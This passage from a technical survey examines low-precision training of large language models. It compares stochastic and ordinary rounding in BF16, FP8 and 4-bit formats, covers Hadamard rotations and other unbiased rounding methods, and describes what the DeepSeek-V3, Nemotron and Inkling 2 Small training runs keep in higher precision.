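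In one example, a weight starts at 0 and the next storable value is 1. The weight receives two updates of 0.5 and then only tiny updates of size ε. In exact arithmetic, it reaches 1 after two steps. With stochastic rounding, it does so three times out of four. Otherwise it stays at 0 until one of the tiny updates rounds up, which takes 1/ε steps on average, or 1,000 steps if ε is 0.001. In a simulation with Adam and a falling learning rate, FP32 training took 4,600 steps to reach the target. BF16 with stochastic rounding took 7,700 on average, and as many as 40,000 in a single run. Raising the minimum learning rate fivefold brought the BF16 average down to about 4,600.

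The theoretical part of the paper has three main results. One says that, on average, gradient descent with stochastic rounding minimizes a slightly different error function from the intended one. As the learning rate approaches zero, the difference becomes

¼ × the sum over all weights of Δᵢ |gᵢ|

where Δᵢ is the gap around weight *i* and gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. This penalty steers training toward flat regions, where rounding a weight does little damage. But it does not shrink along with the learning rate, so on a coarse grid it can outweigh the original error function and bring training to a halt.

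The other two results compare stochastic and ordinary rounding under a simplified Adam that has exact gradients and no running average of them. Each gives an upper limit on how large the gradients can remain after long training. With stochastic rounding, the limit includes a term proportional to the gap. Ordinary rounding doubles this term and adds another, proportional to

(*R*Δ + *L*Δ²) / α

where *R* is the largest possible gradient, *L* limits how fast gradients change, and α is the learning rate. This extra term grows without limit as the learning rate falls. Because these are upper limits, a lower one does not guarantee better training.

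Adam has its own error, which rises with the learning rate. At the usual setting for language models, the error term from stochastic rounding is negligible by comparison if the gap between adjacent representable values is much smaller than the learning rate. For a weight of 0.01, the BF16 gap is about 0.00006, well below the paper's learning rates of around 0.0005. The condition fails for the rare weights near 1, where the gap is 0.0078.

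Ozkara and colleagues trained five models on 20 to 49 billion tokens each, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. Their method kept the weights, gradients and optimizer state in BF16 and used stochastic rounding only when updating the weights.

| Model size | Perplexity, plain BF16 | Perplexity, BF16 with stochastic rounding | Perplexity, mixed precision | Learning rate, stochastic rounding | Learning rate, mixed precision |
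|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 16.38 | 14.07 | 14.45 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| 770 million | 15.28 | 12.63 | 12.83 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.81 | 10.46 | 10.48 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 2.7 billion | 11.67 | 10.22 | 10.31 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.64 | 10.05 | 10.11 | 0.00055 | 0.00036 |

Stochastic rounding did better at every size, though by only 0.2% to 0.9% in the three largest models. The search for the best learning rate was also fairly rough, with three candidates for the largest model. I read the table as evidence that the two methods are about equally good, which is enough to make FP32 weights unnecessary in these runs.

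At the higher learning rates that suited stochastic rounding, mixed precision diverged in three of the five models. Ozkara and colleagues suggest that the rounding noise makes successive gradients less alike, which would keep Adam stable, but they derive this only for a toy model. The BF16 runs used 11% to 30% less memory. They were up to 54% faster than a form of mixed precision that does many operations in FP32, but only 3% to 6% faster than one that does nearly everything in BF16. When several machines hold copies of the same model, they have to draw the same random numbers for the weight update, or the copies will end up with different weights.

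Liang and colleagues got less favorable results, although they also tuned each method. With 1 billion weights, perplexity was 15.64 in plain BF16, 14.35 with stochastic rounding and 14.01 with FP32 weights. With 130 million weights, stochastic rounding removed nearly all of the gap between plain BF16 and FP32. With 350 million, it barely helped: perplexity was 19.16 in plain BF16, 18.72 with stochastic rounding and 15.96 with FP32. Compensated summation, which stores the lost remainders, did no better at that size (18.76), so lost weight updates were probably not the main problem there. The BF16 runs also kept the optimizer state in BF16, which may have contributed. But Ozkara and colleagues found no significant effect of optimizer precision in their own 350-million-weight model, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

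### Weights of 8 bits or fewer

The gaps in FP8 (E4M3) are 16 times wider than in BF16, so the random spread of a weight is about four times larger for the same movement. Nikdan and colleagues measured the effect in language models with FP8 weights. The table gives the prediction error at the end of training, and the last column shows results with their method, which feeds the rounding error back through the optimizer's running average.

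| Model size | With master weights | Stochastic rounding alone | Stochastic rounding with error fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 3.325 | 3.401 | 3.332 |
| 100 million | 2.985 | 3.101 | 2.989 |
| 430 million | 2.649 | 2.838 | 2.654 |
| 800 million | 2.534 | 2.947 | 2.540 |

Without master weights, training with ordinary rounding diverged at every model size. Stochastic rounding alone kept training stable, but its disadvantage grew from 0.08 to 0.41, and the largest model ended up worse than one about half its size. Feeding the rounding error back reduced the disadvantage to less than 0.01. In further training of a 16-billion-weight model with 4-bit integer weights, stochastic rounding alone diverged, while the version with feedback matched training with master weights. At these precisions, stochastic rounding seems to work well only when the remainder is also stored.

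Pretraining with weights stored in 4 bits still produces considerably worse models. Liang and colleagues' optimizer, which does not round at random, reached a perplexity of 17.69 with 1 billion weights stored in NVFP4, better than the 19.07 of ordinary Adam but far from the 14.01 of FP32 storage, although some of the difference comes from doing the multiplications in FP8. *Direct Quantized Training of Language Models with Stochastic Rounding* (2024) showed that training is feasible with weights limited to three values, but it needed 8-bit weights to match BitNet b1.58, a three-valued model that keeps high-precision weights during training.

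Bonin (2026), in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, separated the precision of the working weight from that of the store. The working weights could only be +1 or −1. The usual way to train such a network takes 97 bits per weight: the sign, a hidden FP32 weight and two FP32 running averages for Adam. Bonin replaced everything except the sign with a buffer of 2 to 8 bits. Each training step does the following:

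1. Add the new update to the buffer.
2. If the total points against the weight's current sign and has reached a threshold, flip the weight and subtract that movement from the total.
3. Round what remains to the buffer's grid at random.

Rounding the buffer to the nearest value stopped training at every width. With an 8-bit buffer and a limit on the size of single updates, the prediction error was between 2.3% lower and 2.9% higher than with the usual method, in models with up to 19 million binary weights. A 4-bit buffer did equally well on a small classification task, but on text it trailed the 8-bit buffer by 5.7% in the smallest model and 18.3% in the largest. One step of the 4-bit grid was about 20 times the typical movement per update, and the rounding noise drowned out the signal. To learn well, these networks needed about 8 bits per weight in addition to the 1 bit they used to calculate.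 Bonin also found that a small integer weight with stochastic rounding works as well as the buffer, so the result depends on the number of bits and not on this particular design.

### When the noise costs more than it saves

Preserving small updates does not always improve a model. Shang (2026), in *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, continued training Pythia-410M, a small language model, from a point near the end of its original run. Some runs rounded the weights to an FP8 grid after each update, and others left them in FP32. Ordinary rounding left more than 99% of the weights unchanged at a typical step, yet it gave the best model. The error fell from 2.434 to about 2.421 after 256 updates with ordinary rounding, and to 2.427 with FP32. Stochastic rounding raised it to between 2.447 and 2.450.

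The spread formula suggests why. Late in training, much of each update reflects the random choice of examples, so the updates mostly cancel while their rounding noise accumulates. Near a weight of 0.01, neighboring values in Shang's grid are about 0.001 apart, and the learning rate at this stage was about 0.00004. If every update were that large, the noise after 256 of them would be about 0.003, nearly a third of the weight. Ordinary rounding discards most of the updates, but little is lost at this stage. Stochastic rounding did help early in training, closing about 90% of the gap between ordinary rounding and FP32 when Shang trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch for 10,000 updates.

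Lowering the learning rate late in training also causes a problem with stochastic rounding, because jumps become rarer but each one still covers a whole gap between representable values. Nikdan and colleagues proved that in a simple one-weight model without master weights or feedback, the remaining squared gradient grows in inverse proportion to the learning rate. Their proof assumes that each rounding adds the same amount of noise, however small the update. This is pessimistic for a weight already on a fixed grid, where smaller updates add less noise. The error should then level off at a floor set by the gap, and lowering the rate further would not help. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with stochastic rounding in the backward pass and recommends choosing the precision and the learning-rate schedule together.

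Stochastic rounding also does harm when a number is used once and then discarded, because later roundings have no chance to cancel its error. For values spread evenly across a gap Δ, stochastic rounding has twice the mean squared error of ordinary rounding, Δ²/6 rather than Δ²/12. NVIDIA's paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that training a 1.2-billion-weight model diverged when stochastic rounding was applied to the activations or to the 4-bit copies of the weights in the forward pass. Training remained stable when it was applied to the gradients, whose effects add up in the weights over many steps.

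Even for gradients, the benefit of stochastic rounding depends on the format. In *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization*, Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues (2026) found that training got worse without it. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that it helped with MXFP4 but hurt with HiFloat4, a finer 4-bit format in which ordinary rounding introduces less bias for stochastic rounding to remove.

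## Which calculations of the backward pass tolerate 4 bits

Learning uses gradients in two ways. The backward pass uses them as inputs to multiplications, and the optimizer then accumulates them in the stored weights. The accumulation needs extra bits or some substitute for them. Whether the multiplication inputs need more than 4 bits is a separate question, though people who say that gradients need high precision often don't distinguish the two uses. An experiment can isolate this question by keeping the stored weights and optimizer state in FP32 and rounding only the inputs to the multiplications.

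Training a linear layer takes three multiplications, each with two inputs. In the table, an output gradient is the slope of the error with respect to one of the layer's outputs.

| Multiplication | Inputs | Where a rounding error goes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | weights, activations | the network's output |
| Activation gradients | output gradients, weights | the gradients of every layer below |
| Weight gradients | output gradients, activations | this layer's weight updates |

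Only the inputs are in 4 bits, so "4-bit weight gradients" usually means weight gradients calculated from 4-bit inputs.

### Why gradients are hard to round

The nonzero FP4 values run from 0.5 to 6, a factor of 12. If the largest number in a block maps to 6, ordinary rounding turns everything below 0.25, or 1/24 of the largest number, into zero. Output gradients can easily differ by more than a factor of 24, since a word the network predicts well produces a much smaller gradient than one it predicts badly.

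Activations also have outliers, but many activations can be exactly zero, which 4 bits store without error. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026) examined four late layers of an 8-billion-weight model on a sample text. About 75% of the activations were zero after 4-bit training and 96% after BF16 training. Only 0.03% of the output gradients were zero. The share of zeros depends on the network's design, but in layers like these nearly every output gradient has a rounding error.

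Errors that lean in one direction do the most harm. Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025), in *FP4 All the Way*, worked through the simplest case, a single weight *w* whose best value is *w*\*. The error is ½λ(*w* − *w*\*)², so the true gradient is λ(*w* − *w*\*). Suppose that rounding adds μ to the gradient on average. Training then settles where the rounded gradient averages zero, which is at

*w* = *w*\* − μ/λ

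and this leaves a permanent error of μ²/(2λ). If λ is 2 and μ is 0.1, the weight stops 0.05 short of its best value. More steps don't help, and neither does a lower learning rate. An FP32 master weight doesn't help either, because it adds up wrong gradients as precisely as right ones. If the rounding errors averaged zero, the weight would scatter around *w*\* instead, and a lower learning rate would narrow the scatter. The example assumes a constant bias, whereas in a real network the bias changes as the weights move.

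The belief that gradients need more bits is older than FP4, but a test in *CPT* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gave it little support. *CPT* varied the precision of weights and activations during training, for example between 3 and 8 bits, but held the gradients at a fixed precision on the grounds that they generally need more bits. In the test, an image classifier with 6-bit weights and activations reached 70.31% accuracy with 6-bit gradients and 70.51% with 8-bit gradients. When the gradients cycled between 6 bits and a maximum of 8 to 16 bits, accuracy ranged from 69.45% to 70.32%, with no clear trend as the maximum rose.

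### Random rounding of one input at a time

As the previous section noted, NVIDIA's 1.2-billion-weight model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, tolerated stochastic rounding only in the gradients. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* qualifies this result. Stochastic rounding of every input of the backward pass was hardly better than stochastic rounding of the gradients alone, and the stable runs kept the last four of the model's 20 groups of layers in BF16. With all layers in NVFP4, training diverged early under ordinary rounding, and stochastic rounding alone did not ultimately prevent divergence.

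The company's 12-billion-weight model was more demanding. It converged properly only when the gradients entering both backward multiplications were rounded at random.

Chmiel and colleagues ran a similar test on a 350-million-weight model, applying stochastic rounding to one of the six inputs at a time and ordinary rounding to the other five. Stochastic rounding lowered the training error when applied to the output gradients in both backward multiplications or to the activations in the weight-gradient multiplication, and raised it in the other three positions. The two teams therefore agree about gradients and the forward pass, and differ only on whether stochastic rounding helps the activations in the weight-gradient multiplication.

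### Rotating numbers before rounding them

A Hadamard rotation spreads a large number over its neighbors before rounding. It replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of the whole group. For four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the new ones are

½(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), ½(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d*), ½(*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*), ½(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)

The rotation turns a block of gradients 9, 1, 1, 1 into 6, 4, 4, 4, which FP4 can represent exactly. Without the rotation, scaling the block so that 9 maps to 6 and rounding to FP4 would turn each 1 into 0.75 once the scaling is undone.

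If a program rotates both inputs of a multiplication in the same way, the sum of their products stays the same, so the program never has to undo the rotation. Suppose the matching activations are 1, 2, 0, 1, which rotate to 2, −1, 1, 0.

- Original numbers: 9 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 12
- Rotated numbers: 6 × 2 − 4 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 12
- Original numbers, with the gradients rounded to FP4: 9 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 11.25

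The example is favorable. The same rotation turns 6, 4, 4, 4 back into 9, 1, 1, 1, so it creates an outlier when the data happen to follow its pattern. Unlike a deterministic rotation, a randomized Hadamard rotation guards against this by first flipping the signs at randomly chosen positions, the same ones in both inputs.

A rotation is easiest to use in the weight-gradient multiplication. This multiplication sums over tokens, so the rotation mixes numbers from different tokens and doesn't change the weights. In the activation-gradient multiplication, the program would have to rotate the weights too. Their 4-bit values would then differ between the forward and backward passes, so the backward pass would calculate gradients for a slightly different network.

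NVIDIA's engineers found that rotating the inputs of the weight-gradient multiplication improved their 1.2-billion-weight model, while rotating the inputs of either of the other two multiplications made it worse. They suspect that rotation adds rounding error, which can outweigh the benefit of removing outliers. Varying the size of the rotated groups between 2 and 128 numbers made virtually no difference in this model, and nor did using random signs, but both mattered in the 12-billion-weight model. There, groups of 16 gave a lower error than groups of 4, groups of 128 were slightly better still, and leaving out the random signs made the model worse. A single set of random signs reused throughout training worked as well as new signs for every rotation.

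### Adding the multiplications in stages

Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, looked for the most sensitive of the three multiplications. They trained Llama 3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from scratch on web text, using AMD chips that calculate directly in MXFP4. They first moved the forward multiplication to MXFP4, then the activation gradients as well, and finally the weight gradients, keeping the rest in FP8 at each step. The table shows how many more tokens each run needed than an all-FP8 run to reach a fixed prediction error.

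| Multiplications in MXFP4 | No remedy | Stochastic rounding | Randomized Hadamard | Deterministic Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% |
| Forward and activation gradients | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| All three | 26–27% | did not converge | did not converge | 8–9% |

Without a remedy, computing the activation gradients in 4 bits loses about 2 points, and computing the weight gradients in 4 bits loses about 16. Cim and colleagues conclude that the weight-gradient multiplication causes most of the damage, that it needs protection from outliers, and that adding randomness does not replace this protection.

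The stages are cumulative, so the 16 points measure the effect of 4-bit weight gradients in a network whose other multiplications are already in 4 bits. The effect might be smaller if only the weight gradients were in 4 bits. Small differences in the table are also weak evidence. With deterministic rotation, the run with all three multiplications in MXFP4 needed slightly fewer tokens than the run with two, although it rounded more numbers, so a gap of 2 points may be due to chance.

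### Why stochastic rounding helped in one study and failed in the other

The two studies are consistent about where the problem lies but conflict about the remedy. NVIDIA found rotation useful only for the weight-gradient multiplication, and saw the largest errors in the weight gradients of the last layers, which tolerated 4-bit training least. Its method combines stochastic rounding with randomized rotation, and it used both to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, its 550-billion-weight model. In the AMD experiment, either technique alone prevented convergence.

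The number format may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. NVIDIA also trained an 8-billion-weight model on 1 trillion tokens in MXFP4, with stochastic rounding and randomized rotation, and it converged. Its training error ended about 2.5% above that of BF16 training, compared with 1.5% for NVFP4, and it needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model. Taghian and colleagues likewise found that stochastic rounding helped with MXFP4.

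The same run used MXFP4's blocks of 32, so block size is not a sufficient cause. The size of the rotated groups might still matter, because NVIDIA rotated groups of 32 numbers, matching the block, while Cim and colleagues tested randomized rotation only on groups of 16. But their deterministic rotation did equally well at both sizes, so a mismatch with the block seems unlikely to cause failure.

The type of rotation doesn't resolve the disagreement either. NVIDIA's "random" signs stay fixed for the whole run, and Cim and colleagues do not report how often they drew theirs. If they drew new signs at every step, their rotation was noisier in that sense. But drawing new signs did no harm in NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model, and that model did worse without random signs, the reverse of the AMD result.

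A more promising difference is that NVIDIA kept about 15% of the network, mostly at the end, in BF16, while Cim and colleagues report no such exemption. NVIDIA's own runs with stochastic rounding alone also failed when every layer was in 4 bits. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in an 8-billion-weight model trained on 189 billion tokens. They kept NVIDIA's format and its stochastic rounding of gradients, but removed the rotation and put the last layers in FP4 too. After the first 2,500 steps, the training error spiked above 3 at 205 of the logged steps, and it ended at 2.44, compared with 2.27 for BF16. Another of their runs, also without rotation or BF16 layers, had no such spikes and ended at 2.31. It stored the block scales in a format with a much wider range, but it also updated the array-wide scales less often and simulated the FP4 multiplications in software, so the wider range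 may not fully explain the improvement.

Missing BF16 layers could explain why stochastic rounding was not enough in the AMD experiment, but not why it did worse than ordinary rounding, which converged. One possible reason is that MXFP4 clips some large numbers, and stochastic rounding is correct on average only for numbers between two storable values. The standard MXFP4 rule rounds the scale down to a power of two, so a block's largest number can be nearly 8 after scaling, while the largest storable value is 6. For example, a block with a maximum of 60 gets a scale of 8. The 60 becomes 7.5, which is clipped to 6 and comes back as 48. Stochastic rounding can't correct that bias, and it still adds noise to the other numbers.

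NVIDIA typically rounds MXFP4 scales up to avoid clipping. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) did the same for activations and gradients in a separate MXFP4 run with 8 billion weights and 160 billion tokens. That run used stochastic rounding in the multiplication for activation gradients, and ordinary rounding with a fixed-sign rotation in the one for weight gradients. It converged with a training error 2.11% above BF16. Cim and colleagues instead describe the standard rule, which sets the scale from the largest exponent in the block. Clipping is therefore a plausible cause, but none of these experiments varied the scale rule and the rounding separately.

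### When rounding noise rivals the gradient

Unbiased rounding has a cost in noise, and the cost matters more as the gradient shrinks. Chmiel and colleagues derived a threshold for this. A simplified version gives every weight the same curvature *h* (how fast its gradient changes as it moves), the same typical gradient *g* and the same typical rounding error σ. With a learning rate of α, the expected change in the network's error per weight is

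−α*g*² + ½α²*h*(*g*² + σ²)

The first term is the progress made by moving downhill, and the second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. The learning rate that gives the most progress is *g*² / (*h*(*g*² + σ²)). At that rate, the step achieves the following share of what it would achieve without noise:

*g*² / (*g*² + σ²)

| Gradient divided by rounding noise | Share of progress kept |
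|---|---|
| 3 | 90% |
| 1.73 (√3) | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% |

Chmiel and colleagues set the threshold ratio at √3, where added noise reduces progress most steeply. By their formula, a well-chosen step at the threshold still makes three quarters of the progress of a noiseless one, although they describe training below the threshold as no longer effective. In their test on a simple artificial problem, training stalled when the noise was twice the critical level. The formula still allows 43% of the noiseless progress there, so the learning rate was presumably too high for that much noise. The threshold is therefore better treated as a warning that noise is slowing training considerably than as a hard limit.

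When Chmiel and colleagues raised the precision of the gradients at step 1,000 in a 60-million-weight model, the ratio rose back above √3 and, as predicted, the gap to full-precision training closed immediately. They then trained a 7-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens with 4-bit inputs to all three multiplications, followed by 20 billion tokens with the backward pass in BF16 and the forward pass still in FP4. The second phase closed the remaining gap in training error. The average score on six language tests rose from 57.4 to 58.8, compared with 58.0 for the BF16 model. They also restarted the learning-rate schedule for this phase, so higher precision may not account for all of the improvement.

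NVIDIA got the opposite result with its 12-billion-weight model. For the last 18% of training, it switched only the forward pass to BF16 in one run and only the backward pass in another. Switching the forward pass reduced the gap to FP8 training from 1.5% to 0.5%, while switching the backward pass brought no improvement. NVIDIA's backward pass already rotated the inputs of the weight-gradient multiplication, unlike Chmiel and colleagues', so there may have been less error for higher precision to remove.

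The backward switch is the most direct test of whether gradients need more than 4 bits as inputs to a multiplication. In that model they did not, at least late in training. The test can't measure the effect of 4-bit gradients during the first 82% of the run.

### Unbiased gradients with less noise

If bias and noise are both harmful, the best rounding method would avoid one without adding much of the other. To measure how far the usual methods are from this, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (*Quartet II*, 2026) drew random numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, rounded them to NVFP4 and calculated the mean squared error.

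| Method | Mean squared error | Correct on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding | 0.0090 | No |
| Ordinary rounding, better of two scales | 0.0076 | No |
| Stochastic rounding | 0.0235 | Yes |
| Stochastic rounding, better of two scales | 0.0175 | No |
| MS-EDEN | 0.0094 | Yes |

The "better of two scales" method maps a block's largest number to either 6 or 4, whichever gives the smaller error. This helps ordinary rounding but biases stochastic rounding, because selecting results by their error changes the probabilities that make stochastic rounding correct on average.

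MS-EDEN, the method that the paper introduces, removes the bias by adjusting whole blocks instead of single numbers:

1. Apply a randomized Hadamard rotation to groups of 128 numbers.
2. Round the rotated numbers to FP4 in the ordinary way.
3. For each block of 16, calculate the factor that corrects for the average shrinking or stretching caused by the rounding. It usually lies between 0.94 and 1.06.
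4. Multiply the block's scale by this factor, and round the scale to FP8 at random.

The last step is necessary because FP8 scales are too coarse for such small corrections. Suppose a scale of 1 should become 1.03. The next FP8 value above 1 is 1.125, so stochastic rounding raises the scale to that value 24% of the time and leaves it at 1 otherwise. This requires one random choice per block, on an 8-bit number, instead of sixteen on 4-bit numbers, so the noise stays close to that of ordinary rounding.

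The method must rotate both inputs of a multiplication, including the weights in the activation-gradient multiplication. The weights then have different 4-bit values in the two passes, which NVIDIA's method avoids. Panferov and colleagues tested whether the lower noise outweighed this drawback by training models of 30 to 200 million weights, first with only parts of the backward pass in NVFP4 and the rest in higher precision. MS-EDEN did better than stochastic rounding wherever both could be used. Even with the weights rounded again for the backward pass, it did better than stochastic rounding with those weights left unrounded. In complete 4-bit training, which also used a better forward pass, the gap to BF16 was at least 20% smaller than with earlier methods. In models of up to 1.9 billion weights, the gap was 15% to 25% smaller, though scores on practical tests did not differ significantly.

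A larger comparison, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), suggests that only the gradients need this treatment. In a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, applying MS-EDEN to every input of the backward pass had no clear advantage over applying it to the gradients alone. With the last 15% of the layers in BF16, none of the backward methods tested stood out, including one that simply chose the better of two scales and did not try to remove bias. With every layer in 4 bits, the methods differed slightly, and the best result came from using MS-EDEN on the gradients and the better of two scales on the weights and activations. But the gap to BF16 kept growing during training with all of the methods, so better rounding of the backward pass did not fix whatever was wrong in the last layers.

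Agrusa and colleagues then improved NVIDIA's 2025 method in four steps and trained the same model on 1 trillion tokens. The final gap to BF16 fell by 0.36 percentage points, to just under 0.81%. The largest gain came from the step that replaced stochastic rounding of the gradients with MS-EDEN, although this step also improved the scales of the other backward inputs. Another step extended randomized rotation to the activation-gradient multiplication and drew new signs throughout training. This also helped, although rotating those inputs had made NVIDIA's 1.2-billion-weight model worse.

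The comparison also gives a reason to distrust short experiments on rounding, because the ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion training tokens, and the weaker methods often looked better at first. Panferov and colleagues trained their largest models on only 38 billion tokens.

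## What large FP8 and FP4 training runs still keep in high precision

When a company says it trained a model in FP4, it usually means that most of the linear layers multiplied 4-bit inputs. The stored weights and often the last layers of the network stay in 16 or 32 bits. Some of these exceptions have turned out to be necessary, while others remain because they add little overhead and nobody wanted to risk an expensive run by removing them.

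### DeepSeek-V3 and FP8

Large training runs used FP8 before FP4. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the first openly released large model to use FP8 in training was DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the FP8 format E4M3 for the inputs to all three matrix multiplications of a linear layer. Earlier methods had used E5M2, which has more range and less resolution, for the backward pass. DeepSeek didn't need the extra range because it gave each group of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale.

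Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and DeepSeek's engineers found that the FP8 circuits of NVIDIA's H800 chip kept only about 14 bits of the running sum. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. Once a 14-bit sum reaches 4,096, it can change only in steps of 0.5, and the chip cuts off anything smaller, just as coarse storage loses small weight updates. DeepSeek's program therefore moved the partial sum to FP32 after every 128 products. If the products average 1, the partial sum reaches only about 128, where the steps are 1/64.

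DeepSeek kept the master weights and weight gradients in FP32 but stored Adam's two averages in BF16, and saw no drop in performance. It also used BF16 or FP32 for the embeddings (which turn tokens into lists of numbers), the output layer, attention, normalization and the selection of experts. In trials of about 1 trillion tokens on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with BF16, a difference DeepSeek considers within the range of chance.

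### Ten trillion tokens with 4-bit multiplications

NVIDIA trained its 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and trained the same design in FP8 for comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* also gives averages for groups of tests:

| Tests | FP8 | NVFP4 |
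|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Programming | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

The near tie on MMLU-Pro is partly luck, because the two models differ by more than 3 points on several individual tests, in both directions. NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the lower programming score, since one of the two programming results dropped at the last checkpoint. It ran all these tests in BF16, so the scores are for a network trained with 4-bit multiplications but tested without them.

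The models differ more consistently in their prediction error on held-out text. The FP4 model's error stayed less than 1% above the FP8 model's while the learning rate was constant, then rose to just over 1.5% above it as the rate fell during the last fifth of training. Agrusa and colleagues saw the gap widen at the same stage in two other models, with both NVIDIA's method and their own improved version. This may be because weights settle more precisely at a low learning rate, so rounding error in the forward pass makes up more of the remaining error. That would fit the finding that switching only the forward pass to BF16 late in training cut the gap to 0.5%.

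A gap of 1.5% is not negligible. In NVIDIA's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4, making up one percentage point took 36% more training tokens.

Switching both passes to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the gap to FP8 completely. Switching later, for less than the last 1% of training, helped less, presumably because the learning rate was by then too low for the weights to adjust. Switching only the forward pass puts only about 6% of the run's total computation in BF16. All these switches rely on the FP32 master weights, which still hold digits that the 4-bit copies round away. A BF16 forward pass can use some of those digits immediately.

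### Nemotron 3 Ultra and its 0.4% gap

NVIDIA then applied the method to larger models. *Stage 0*, its guide to pretraining Nemotron 3 Super, describes a run of 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion weights, followed the same method for 20 trillion tokens. The last 16 of its 108 layers stayed in higher precision, as did the embeddings, the attention projections, some smaller projections and the modules that predict tokens beyond the next one.

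NVIDIA reports that Ultra's training error was less than 0.4% above that of BF16 training. It measured this gap by copying the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switching each copy to BF16 and training it on 74 billion more tokens, rather than by training a second Ultra in BF16 from the start.

| Copy made after | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
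| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The last figure probably reflects a failure that affected both versions at that point, described below. In the other two comparisons, the gap was still a little wider at the end than at the start. Each copy also started from weights trained in 4-bit precision for trillions of tokens, and had only 74 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the full run, to recover. NVIDIA treats the copies as a stand-in for a full BF16 run because the 12-billion-weight model recovered well after such a switch. But that model needed 1.8 trillion tokens to recover fully, so the gap to a model trained in BF16 from the start could be larger than 0.4%.

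Ultra's training failed at around 8 trillion tokens because the engineers had cut precision outside the 4-bit multiplications. To send less data between chips, they had begun summing the output layer's weight gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Ultra has two extra modules that predict later tokens through the same output layer, and the training program multiplies each module's error by only 0.05. Their gradients were so small beside the main ones that BF16 lost nearly all of their contribution. Training became stable again after the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored FP32.

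A second failure, at around 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop it, so 4-bit rounding was not sustaining it, although rounding earlier in the run might have contributed. Going back to 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate from there helped, and NVIDIA then shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

### A 4-bit forward pass from pretraining to release

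Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, uses "4-bit" in a narrower sense. Its Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 594 billion weights, 17 billion of them active for each token, according to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Its *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* explains that only the forward pass of the expert layers uses NVFP4. The backward pass uses stochastic rounding and MXFP8, an FP8 format with one scale for every 32 numbers.

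"End-to-end" here means that the formats stay the same from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning, so the 4-bit model needs no separate calibration before release. NVIDIA used 4-bit inputs in both the forward and backward passes during Ultra's pretraining, but then had to choose formats and scales for the finished model in a separate step.

Like Chmiel and colleagues, the company considers bias more harmful than noise in the backward pass. That is a reason to use unbiased rounding, but it doesn't by itself require 8 bits. Switching the backward pass to BF16 late in training didn't improve NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model, so Inkling's backward pass may need fewer than 8 bits.

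Keeping the backward pass in MXFP8 limits the gain in speed. On the GB300 chips that Thinking Machines Lab used, NVFP4 multiplications can run three times as fast as MXFP8 ones. The forward pass does a third of a linear layer's arithmetic, so if training consisted only of that layer's arithmetic, switching the forward pass to NVFP4 would reduce the time from 3 units to about 2.33, a speedup of 29%. The company measured speedups of 8% in pretraining and 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model also generates long answers using forward passes alone.

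The table compares the four main runs. NVIDIA based Ultra on the method of the 12-billion-weight run, so Ultra probably kept its master weights and optimizer state in FP32.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | NVIDIA, 12 billion weights | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward inputs | FP8 | NVFP4 | NVFP4 | NVFP4 in expert layers |
| Backward inputs | FP8 | NVFP4 | NVFP4 | MXFP8 |
| Sums inside multiplications | FP32 after every 128 products | FP32 | FP32 | FP32 |
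| Stored weight gradients | FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | unconfirmed |
| Master weights | FP32 | FP32 | probably FP32 | unconfirmed |
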